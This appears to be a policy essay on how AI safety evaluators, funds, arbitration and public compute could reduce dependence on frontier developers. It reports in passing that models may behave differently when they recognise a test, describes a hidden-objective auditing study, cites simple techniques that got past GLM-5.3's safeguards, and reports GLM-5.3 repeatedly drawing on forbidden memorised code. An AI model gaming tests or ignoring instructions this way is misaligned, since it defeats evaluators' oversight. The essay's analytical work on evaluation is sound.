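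When a law requires developers to be audited, the few organisations able to do the audits can demand better terms. But five developers would need five audits a year under the Illinois law and ten under the FRONTIER AI Act, and even METR has only a small staff. If the qualified organisations can't do all of them, officials will be tempted to approve weaker evaluators so that the deadline doesn't act as a ban on developers who can't find an auditor.

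### When the regulator needs the company's help

A broad right of access is less useful to an office that doesn't know what to ask for. When the Commission demands access to a model, it has to specify the components it wants. If its officials have never heard of a monitoring tool, they may leave it out, and the developer has little reason to tell them. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone.

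An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised the same problem in November. Uuk summarises the letter as saying that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. The signatories also want the Commission to go through its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

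The Commission has started to respond by building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' statements, according to etailment. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. It has also set up channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a developer's model, who could tell it about records it doesn't know to request. These measures will take time to produce results, but a legal power remains in force while staff learn to use it, whereas a voluntary agreement might expire.

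Kalkar and colleagues propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid evaluation result, to address cases where developers withhold evidence. Under a law that requires only a completed audit, a developer can gain by hiding a bad record, because the auditor has to reach a conclusion from the remaining evidence. If the auditor can instead report that it couldn't verify the developer's claim, hiding the record may harm the developer as much as showing it. They also want an arbitrator to settle disputes over access, so that neither the developer nor the auditor decides alone what the auditor needs.

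### When a developer leaves the market

Developers can avoid a law by not offering their products where it applies. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi over the state's age-verification law. Withdrawals can be temporary, though. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it within about a month with new privacy measures and age checks.

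A developer's threat to leave is more credible against a small market. A state with 3 million people offers little revenue, and the developer may also fear that other states will copy the state's law. The EU has about 450 million people, so leaving it altogether would be very costly. A developer could more easily sell its ordinary models there and withhold its most powerful one. Anthropic has treated Mythos 5.1 roughly this way, although it gave other reasons for limiting the release. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

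Withholding a model from a country also doesn't remove the danger to that country. A criminal can use a model in one country to attack a hospital in another, and the agents that attacked European systems this summer were not on the European market. The country would lose both the model's benefits and its legal right to test it. Developers would find it harder to avoid several countries with the same law, but the United States, where most of them are based, might retaliate. Bloomberg notes that the planned investigations could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

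### When the law outlasts the test

Evaluation methods change quickly, so a law that names particular tests could force companies to keep passing them after they stop being informative. Audits under Illinois's law begin about 18 months after it passed. If frontier capabilities keep doubling every four months, as the British government estimated in April, they will grow about 23-fold in that time. Developers would also have those 18 months to train their models to do well on any test named in the statute.

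Legislators have mostly left specific tests out of the law, which keeps it from becoming outdated as methods change. The FRONTIER AI Act would ask CAISI to develop standards, California asks evaluators to document their own methods, and Ohio's bill treats obsolete methods as grounds for losing a licence. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major update to the model. Annual audits alone can't keep conclusions current, because a developer may release several models between audits.

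Flexible laws shift the bargaining to the body that writes the standards. Developers know most about how the models work and can send more experts to a consultation than any evaluator can, so they may win concessions in a technical annex that they couldn't get in the statute. A legislature can limit this by leaving only the tests to be updated and setting in the statute whatever doesn't depend on current science, such as the auditor's right to see records, its right to publish and the penalty for refusing.

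## Common terms, pooled funding and assigned evaluators

A developer that can choose among several evaluators rarely has to refuse any of them, because it can propose its terms to each and sign with whichever objects least. A law that only requires an audit doesn't prevent this. Evaluators could prevent it by agreeing to refuse work that doesn't meet certain minimum terms. Alternatively, someone other than the developer could pay the evaluators, choose them, or do both.

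### The evaluators' letter

The public letter published the day Anthropic appointed Accenture was an attempt to set common terms. By October it had more than 200 signatories, according to Reuters. Besides conditions on ownership and business ties, the letter's proposed terms include independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

These demands depend on one another. An evaluator that controls its findings still has little to publish without enough access, and it may lose that access after one unwelcome report if the developer can retaliate. Retaliation is hard to prove, because a developer that ends an arrangement can say its priorities have changed. A contract could fix the length of access in advance and require several months' notice before it ends, which would at least protect the evaluator while it publishes.

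Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators, while Reuters describes the signatories as researchers. The letter doesn't bind developers, and researchers who sign it don't commit their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI made their own, vaguer promises about editorial freedom. Accenture took up its appointment even though its other business with Anthropic appears to break one of the letter's conditions.

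SecureBio has also accepted less than the letter asks for, since it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review. METR, which is harder to replace, still got much stronger publication rights. An evaluator that is easier to replace would be at greater risk from a rival that accepts less.

### The temptation to leave a united front

Interchangeable evaluators gain by bargaining as a bloc, but each may gain more by leaving once the others have joined. In the earlier model, one developer needs an evaluation from any one of several equally suitable evaluators. If all the evaluators form a bloc, the bloc and the developer each get half the value. If one evaluator leaves, the developer can choose between the bloc and the outsider. The Shapley value then gives the developer two thirds, the outsider one sixth, and the bloc one sixth, which its remaining members share.

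| Number of evaluators | Each one's share if all compete | Each one's share if all join the bloc | Share of one that leaves | Share of each one that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

In the model, neither of two evaluators has a reason to leave a common front. If there are three, one that leaves loses nothing and halves the share of the others, and if there are six, it doubles its own share. A common front is therefore more fragile when it has more members, and a developer can break it by offering one of them a slightly better deal. The model exaggerates this danger for specialised work, because an evaluator that leaves can't do a biological assessment unless it has its own biologists. It also leaves out reputation, which may matter a great deal in a field where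 most of the senior people know one another.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of independent evaluators, has published a standard, AEF-1, that requires less of its members than a boycott would. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation and, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes a list of questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the group's launch in San Diego, with speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI.

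Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to SecureBio's answers for OpenAI's Astra model, OpenAI agreed to five and SecureBio got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall.

AEF-1 didn't get SecureBio more time, but it gave the public a benchmark, without which few readers could judge whether four days was reasonable. The disclosure hurts a developer only if customers or legislators care about it, though, and they may stop noticing if every evaluation falls short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. The forum could give developers a stronger reason to comply by reserving a label for evaluations that meet the full standard. A developer could still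 buy a four-day test but couldn't advertise it under that label.

The people who write common terms can write them in their own favour. Established evaluators might demand security arrangements that only a large organisation can afford, which would keep out new competitors. Developers might write themselves an easier standard. The Frontier Model Forum has already described its members' practices for third-party assessments, which they carry out "where appropriate". The description may be useful to companies that have never arranged an assessment, but a developer that follows it still decides when one is appropriate. A minimum standard can also become a limit, because once 20 days is the published standard, an evaluator that needs 40 has to justify the extra time.

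### Competition law

Evaluators that agree on terms are competitors, so competition law limits what they can do together. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was an illegal boycott, even if the fees had been too low. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. A joint refusal to test any model for less than $2 million would look much like the conduct in these cases, and nonprofit status would not in itself excuse the participants.

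Rules that protect independence are easier to defend under competition law. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. A rule against evaluators doing other business with the developers they evaluate has a similar purpose. Disclosure standards such as AEF-1 probably carry the least legal risk, since each evaluator can still accept four days if it discloses this. A legislature could remove most of the remaining risk by writing the minimum terms into law.

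### Joint testing by governments

Government institutes don't compete for contracts, and they already have a shared organisation. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guidance for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

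In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. A later exercise covered ten languages and used models from Mistral and Google. The developers had published the parameters of these models, so the institutes could practise together without negotiating for access. The exercises helped them learn how small differences in method change a score, which they would need to know before relying on one another's results.

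In principle, joint testing could also improve the institutes' terms. A developer that gets ten separate requests can satisfy the least demanding institute and tell the others that a government has already tested its model. If one institute tested on behalf of all ten, the developer would face a single request, and smaller institutes would get results they could not obtain alone. But the developer would also have to share its model's weaknesses with ten governments instead of one, which would give it a better reason to refuse.

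The members have not settled how much to share, even among evaluators. A discussion reported by UK AISI left open what information evaluators should publish and how flexible their report templates should be. Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency, except for material such as weapons-related datasets and methods of breaking safeguards.

The governments behind national AI safety institutes can have very different interests. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them, although both countries belong to the same network of institutes. The members can share methods, but they can't bargain as a bloc while one of them wants first access.

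### A pooled fund

Under pooled funding, a developer's payment is not tied to any particular evaluator. An early proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), suggested that each leading company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly to ease competition-law worries about rivals pooling their money.

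If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year, enough for almost 80 evaluations at the earlier estimate of $1.9 million. Evaluators couldn't staff nearly that many, so money would not be the main constraint. Capital spending is an awkward basis for the fee because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies, whose capital spending pays for the data centres. Total spending on compute would be a fairer basis.

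The larger weakness of this plan is that companies could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same problem at Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board's first six years, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law requiring developers to pay fees in advance, based on how much evaluation their models are likely to need and how complex the work is. Frontier developers would pay first, and companies that deploy AI would join later. The fees would go to a fund administrator that operates under the body that licenses evaluators but has its own governance, in which developers and evaluators would have no role. A public body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would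 publish a review of its accounts every year.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The first would pay for ordinary evaluations. The second would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting models after a fix. The administrator would release this reserve when documented evidence or risks called for it, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The other three accounts would cover shared methods and new evaluators, public reports on overall findings, and the fund's running costs.

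The reserve matters because a bad result usually creates more work. Suppose an evaluator finds a fault two weeks before its contract ends. If the developer controls the budget, it can fix the fault, announce the fix and decline to pay for a retest. With a reserve, the evaluator or a second team can check the fix without asking the developer for money.

Evaluators would apply to the fund for work by submitting plans that state the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow rules on conflicts of interest would first reject technically inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest. It could rotate work among the qualified evaluators. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator after each completed stage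 and wouldn't pay more for a favourable result or for a large number of faults.

This would remove evaluators' fear of losing a client but make them depend on the administrator instead. An evaluator that fell out with the committee could lose all its income from the fund at once, whereas today it can look for another developer or donor. Some of the paper's authors work for small evaluators that could benefit from the account for new entrants. Without such an account, though, the fund might keep paying only METR and a few others.

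Developers could also influence the fund without choosing any evaluators. The paper takes drug regulation as one of its models. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and the fees now cover about two thirds of its budget for human drugs. Congress renews the scheme every five years, after the agency and the industry have negotiated targets, including review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Economists at the agency disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, an industry that pays for reviews can weaken them by bargaining over speed, without intervening in individual decisions. AI developers could similarly agree to a higher fee in return for a rule that evaluations take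 no more than ten days.

Politicians could capture the fund too. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), another of the paper's models. The commission removed the board's chair, William Duhnke, in 2021, and his successor, Erica Williams, resigned in 2025 at the request of the commission's chair. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body need not be part of the government, but someone would still have to appoint its leaders.

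### Binding arbitration over access

A fund can pay an evaluator to read a developer's records, but it can't force the developer to hand them over. Kalkar and colleagues would give that power to an arbitration authority. The evaluator would record what it wants, why, and how a refusal would affect the assessment. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative. If they still disagreed, the authority would make a legally binding decision on whether the alternative was good enough or the developer had to meet the original request. The proposal borrows from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms suggest other ways of meeting researchers' requests for data.

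This resembles Major League Baseball's system for salary disputes, in which the arbitrator has to pick either the player's figure or the team's. The rule changes what each side asks for. Suppose an evaluator wants 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and the developer offers 100. If the arbitrator is likely to split the difference, the evaluator has a reason to ask for 2,000 and the developer to offer none. If the arbitrator has to choose one of the two proposals, the more reasonable one will probably win, so the evaluator might ask for 700 and the developer might offer 500, and they may settle before the hearing.

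Arbitration also changes what happens when talks fail. Under a voluntary agreement, the evaluator gets nothing if the developer refuses. Under arbitration, it can expect whatever the authority is likely to award, so an evaluator with a good case doesn't have to accept a bad offer. The authority has to decide quickly, though. When the whole test lasts four business days, a ruling after two weeks comes too late unless the launch has to wait for it.

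Evaluators could try arbitration without new legislation, because a developer can agree to it in a private contract and American courts generally enforce the resulting awards. But a developer strong enough to dictate access can also refuse the arbitration clause, or accept it and later decline to renew the contract of an evaluator that used it.

Arbitrators can favour the side they see more often. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) found that employees did worse against employers that had appeared in several cases. Part of the reason may be that large employers have better lawyers or settle their weak cases early. A standing authority whose members the parties don't appoint would reduce the risk of favouritism. Even so, five developers would appear before it repeatedly, and each would learn which arguments work.

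### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state regulator.

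The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit. Technical staff then returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

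Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and became more truthful only at the plants assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

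The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, which in a bell-shaped distribution would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, improved most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. An auditor with an assigned client no longer loses business by reporting a violation, but it could still take a bribe or skip the measurements to save money. Back-checks address both temptations. Suppose a favour worth $500,000 would persuade an evaluator to hide a fault, but it would lose future work worth $3 million if a back-check exposed the fault. Checking one evaluation in ten would cost the dishonest evaluator $300,000 on average, which is too little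 to deter it, but checking one in five would raise the average cost to $600,000, which is more than the favour is worth.

### More evaluators, more choice

Credit ratings suggest that whether adding evaluators makes the field more independent depends on who chooses the evaluator. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and for years Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that in industries where a third agency, Fitch, gained the most market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

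Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later argued that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway, and they found no effect of competition once they allowed for this. New competitors can also be stricter. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, it set a higher standard for each rating than the established agency did, which let strong insurers distinguish themselves.

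AI developers could use a strict newcomer in the same way if customers could tell a strict evaluation from a lenient one. Few can yet, so the worrying result for Fitch is the better guide. Assigning evaluators avoids the problem because a developer can't reward leniency if it doesn't choose its evaluator. Programmes that train and fund new evaluators would therefore do more good if evaluators were assigned than if each new one gave developers another option.

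### Where the comparison with factories weakens

Few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney. Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further, and a developer could exploit this. Suppose six evaluators are qualified and only one is lenient. A random draw gives the developer a one in six chance of getting the lenient one. If the developer has recently hired four of the strict ones for small jobs, and the rules exclude evaluators with recent contracts, the chance rises to one in two. Wealthy people use a similar tactic in divorces, consulting several leading lawyers so that none can represent the other spouse. To prevent this, the rules could ignore small contracts or let the committee decide whether a conflict is serious enough to exclude an evaluator.

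Secret technology adds to the drawbacks of rotation, because much of what evaluators learn about one developer is useless at the next, and each change exposes a developer's secrets to another group of outsiders. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies do. A term of three or four years would preserve much of the expertise and still prevent a permanent relationship. An organisation could also keep the assignment but change the team, although its managers would still have a reason to keep the client happy.

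The hardest problem is that there is no agreed true answer to check evaluators' results against. In Gujarat, a back-check compared two measurements of the same gas with a legal limit. If two teams test whether a model can help design a pathogen and only one succeeds, the other may have been lazy, unlucky or less skilled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but most dangerous AI abilities have no legal limit, so a regulator may not know when to act even with an accurate report.

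A back-check can still establish whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported, followed its plan and kept complete logs. That would catch fraud and laziness but not honest mistakes. To measure skill, Kalkar and colleagues suggest blind tests like those used in forensic laboratories, where staff don't know which cases are real. Such tests need cases with known answers, which AI researchers have shown they can create. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a team led by Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four groups to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. This suggests that a low score can reflect poor access as well as poor skill, so a fair test has to give evaluators the access they would have in a real assessment.

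Developers could also get around back-checks by finding out which evaluations the inspectors will examine. The audit firm KPMG did something similar between 2015 and 2017, when it hired former PCAOB staff and used leaked lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which let it improve the paperwork in advance. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, and several of those involved faced criminal charges. There are so few AI evaluators that former colleagues would probably work on both sides of an inspection. The inspectors could make a leak far less useful by choosing the sample only after the evaluators had handed in their reports and logs.

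## Ways to need less from developers

Pooled fees and random assignment change who pays and who picks an evaluator, but the developer still has to supply the model. A safety body can also arrange to need less from developers, as the weaker party does in Emerson's account. It can test models that anyone may download or buy, run them on publicly owned computers, and perhaps one day study a frontier model that a government has built. This work can continue during a refusal like the one Britain's institute met in September 2026, so the body still has something to publish and its staff stay in practice.

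### Models anyone can download

An evaluator needs very little from the developer of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. CAISI, an American centre, downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It sent no questions to Z.ai's service, so the company could not see the tests, block the account or substitute another version. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

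CAISI also needed nobody's approval to contradict Z.ai, which had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that it had written and kept private. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on that test, 19 points behind Opus 4.8. On a well-known public test it was only 12 points behind, perhaps because models can train on public questions.

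The administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on leading models, but the centre published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September. These assessments also included scores for American models such as Mythos Preview. Either the order allowed reports on Chinese models, or CAISI did not apply it strictly.

Evaluators who download an open-weight model get deeper access than most can negotiate with a developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which an evaluator only asks questions and reads answers, from white-box access to the parameters, design, training data and development records. Open weights give evaluators the parameters and design, so they can study what happens inside the model or retrain it to test whether it can do things it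 refuses to do. They usually still lack the training data and the company's records, so they may find a fault without learning what caused it.

Bodies that developers rarely invite can do this work too. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which did not receive the first Mythos model, published a test of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In a warning to software makers published the same week, the nonprofit Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

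A high score on such tests may still partly reflect the model's memory of public code. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). When Irregular forbade this in separate tests, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the model.

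### How far open models lag

Researchers usually express open models' lag as the time since the best closed models performed as well as a new open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index of capabilities. That lag equals 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The British AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used outside data and gave a range of four to eight months.

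AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that take many steps to attack. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but only matched one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined index for GLM-5.3.

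| Estimate | Date | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

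There is reason to expect that the gap has widened again, though the last two rows don't prove it because they cover different models and tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen, and the institute warned that open models might not repeat them as quickly. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, an August model, is at the level closed models had reached before those jumps.

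The lag also grows between open releases. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models in hacking when it came out in June. A body still using it on 1 September would have been studying abilities that closed models had shown almost seven months earlier.

### Models on sale

An evaluator can also buy access to a closed model after its release, like any other customer. This is a good way to test the safeguards that customers get, especially if the evaluator buys anonymously, so that the developer can't prepare a special version for it.

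Car testing offers a precedent for evaluating a product without needing its maker's consent. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesels emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, although such cars had passed official laboratory tests. The company offered other explanations for more than a year, and didn't admit that it had installed cheating software until regulators threatened to use their legal power to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

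Paid testing may cost less than the $1 million estimated earlier from undiscounted prices. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, probably after the discount on repeated text. At that rate, 2,000 attempts of 73.1 million tokens each would cost about $124,000. The same evaluation of GLM-5.2 would cost about $67,000. A body with a modest budget could therefore test models already on sale without free usage credits.

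A safety body that buys access like any other customer gets the model with its filters on. To measure the full hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI used versions with the external filters off, which the public can't buy. The developer also sees the test questions and can change the model halfway through the evaluation. Paid testing happens too late to get faults fixed before launch, and it can't cover models like Mythos 5.1 that never go on general sale.

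### Protection from bans and lawsuits

Safety testing looks a lot like misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot 500 questions about making poisons may be checking its refusals or trying to make a poison, and an automatic system may close the account either way. The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported in a 2024 article on copying by image generators that Midjourney had banned Southen after he published results, and again when he opened a new account.

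*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. A legal safe harbour would stop a company from suing researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would stop it from closing their accounts. To keep out people who merely claim to be researchers, a university or another independent body could vet applicants in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a ban. In their advice to California, Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbours for outside evaluators.

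The threat of a lawsuit can stop research even if nobody sues. Suppose a research group with an annual budget of $1 million thinks a test carries a 2 per cent chance of a suit that would cost $2 million to defend. The expected cost is only $40,000, but the suit would bankrupt the group, so it may drop the test. In 2023 the social network X did sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hateful posts. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year and wrote that X wanted to punish the centre for its speech, but the centre had already had to pay lawyers.

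American law partly protects AI researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people who hack in good faith to find security flaws. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research on bias or dangerous knowledge. In 2024 the government declined to create a copyright-law exemption for such AI research, partly because the main obstacle seemed to be account bans rather than copyright law.

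With a safe harbour, a researcher who pays for access can publish a way around a model's filters without losing the account, but still can't see training records or an unreleased model. Companies reasonably worry that detailed instructions will reach criminals before a fix is ready. Giving the company a fixed period to respond before publication, as is common in software security, would address that worry without letting the company delay publication forever.

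### Publicly owned computers

Testing open-weight models also takes hardware, but the public supply is larger for this purpose than comparisons with developers suggest. A model with 750 billion parameters, each stored in one byte (the format CAISI used for GLM-5.2), needs 750 gigabytes of memory plus some working space. Twelve of the 96-gigabyte chips in Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer would hold it. One per cent of the machine, about 54 chips, could run four copies. If each copy processed 20,000 tokens a second, including repeated text, the four would finish the 2,000 long attempts in about three weeks.

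The British institute is better placed than most because it has advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, though that figure covers whole facilities, not a budget the institute can spend. In the United States, a federal task force recommended in 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in 2024 that relied partly on gifts from companies, including computing credits from Microsoft and model credits from OpenAI, so researchers who used those credits still depended on developers. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, but building it requires separate funding.

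An evaluator can use public computers to run open models, rehearse new tests and analyse transcripts without showing the material to the company under review. They don't help with testing a closed model, whose parameters stay on the developer's servers. For occasional tests, renting commercial servers is simpler than waiting for a turn on a shared machine.

### Models built with public money

A government could go further and build a model for evaluators to study. Switzerland has done this on a small scale. In 2025 two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, together with its training data and methods. Training took roughly 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $18 million at $3 per chip-hour. Researchers can trace a fault in Apertus back to the data, which they can't do with GLM-5.2. But Apertus was far from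 the frontier when it came out, so its faults may differ from those of the most capable models.

Larger projects still fall well short of what developers spend. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to open models from the Allen Institute for AI. That is about $30 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch also found that OpenAI used most of its research compute that year for experiments rather than final training runs, so a government that budgeted only for the final run would run out of money early.

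The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, costing €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. A year's funding would be comparable with OpenAI's 2024 spending, though developers have grown since, and more than 100 times the British institute's annual budget. If evaluation were the only aim, the money would do far more good spent on staff and tests.

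A public model might also give a government more bargaining power, because a defence ministry with a tolerable alternative can more credibly refuse to buy from a developer that rejects an audit. But the government would then be a developer itself, and its safety institute would have to judge a product that ministers had paid for and wanted to succeed.

### A refusal in July 2026

Suppose an institute had asked to test the best American models in July 2026, been refused, and instead tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives results for both Kimi K3 and the American models, so we can compare what the institute would have learned with what it would have missed.

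Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. The institute could have warned businesses that a model about to become freely available could take over a small, poorly defended network once it had a way in. It could also have assumed that the best closed models were at least as capable. If open models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months and, as the British government estimated, abilities double every four months, the closed models would have been about 2 to 3.4 times as capable.

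That estimate would have missed a difference in kind. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. An institute that saw only Kimi K3's score could not have predicted the closed models' score by scaling it up, because Kimi K3 scored zero. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

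The institute would also have learned nothing about whether the American developers' filters worked, because Kimi K3 has different safeguards. It could have tested those filters later by paying for access, if the models went on sale. It still would not have known how the companies used the models internally, with what permissions and under whose supervision.

Even the test of Kimi K3 depended partly on Moonshot's choices. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, before the company had released the parameters, and they could run only a few tests because of limits in how the model was hosted. Until it releases a model's parameters, an open-weight developer has the same control over the model as a closed developer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its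 safeguards.

### The price of relying on substitutes

Open weights help criminals as well as evaluators. A developer that publishes a dangerous model can't withdraw the copies, monitor their use or stop people from removing the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a rival product, but CAISI had already found in its own agent tests that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop attacks.

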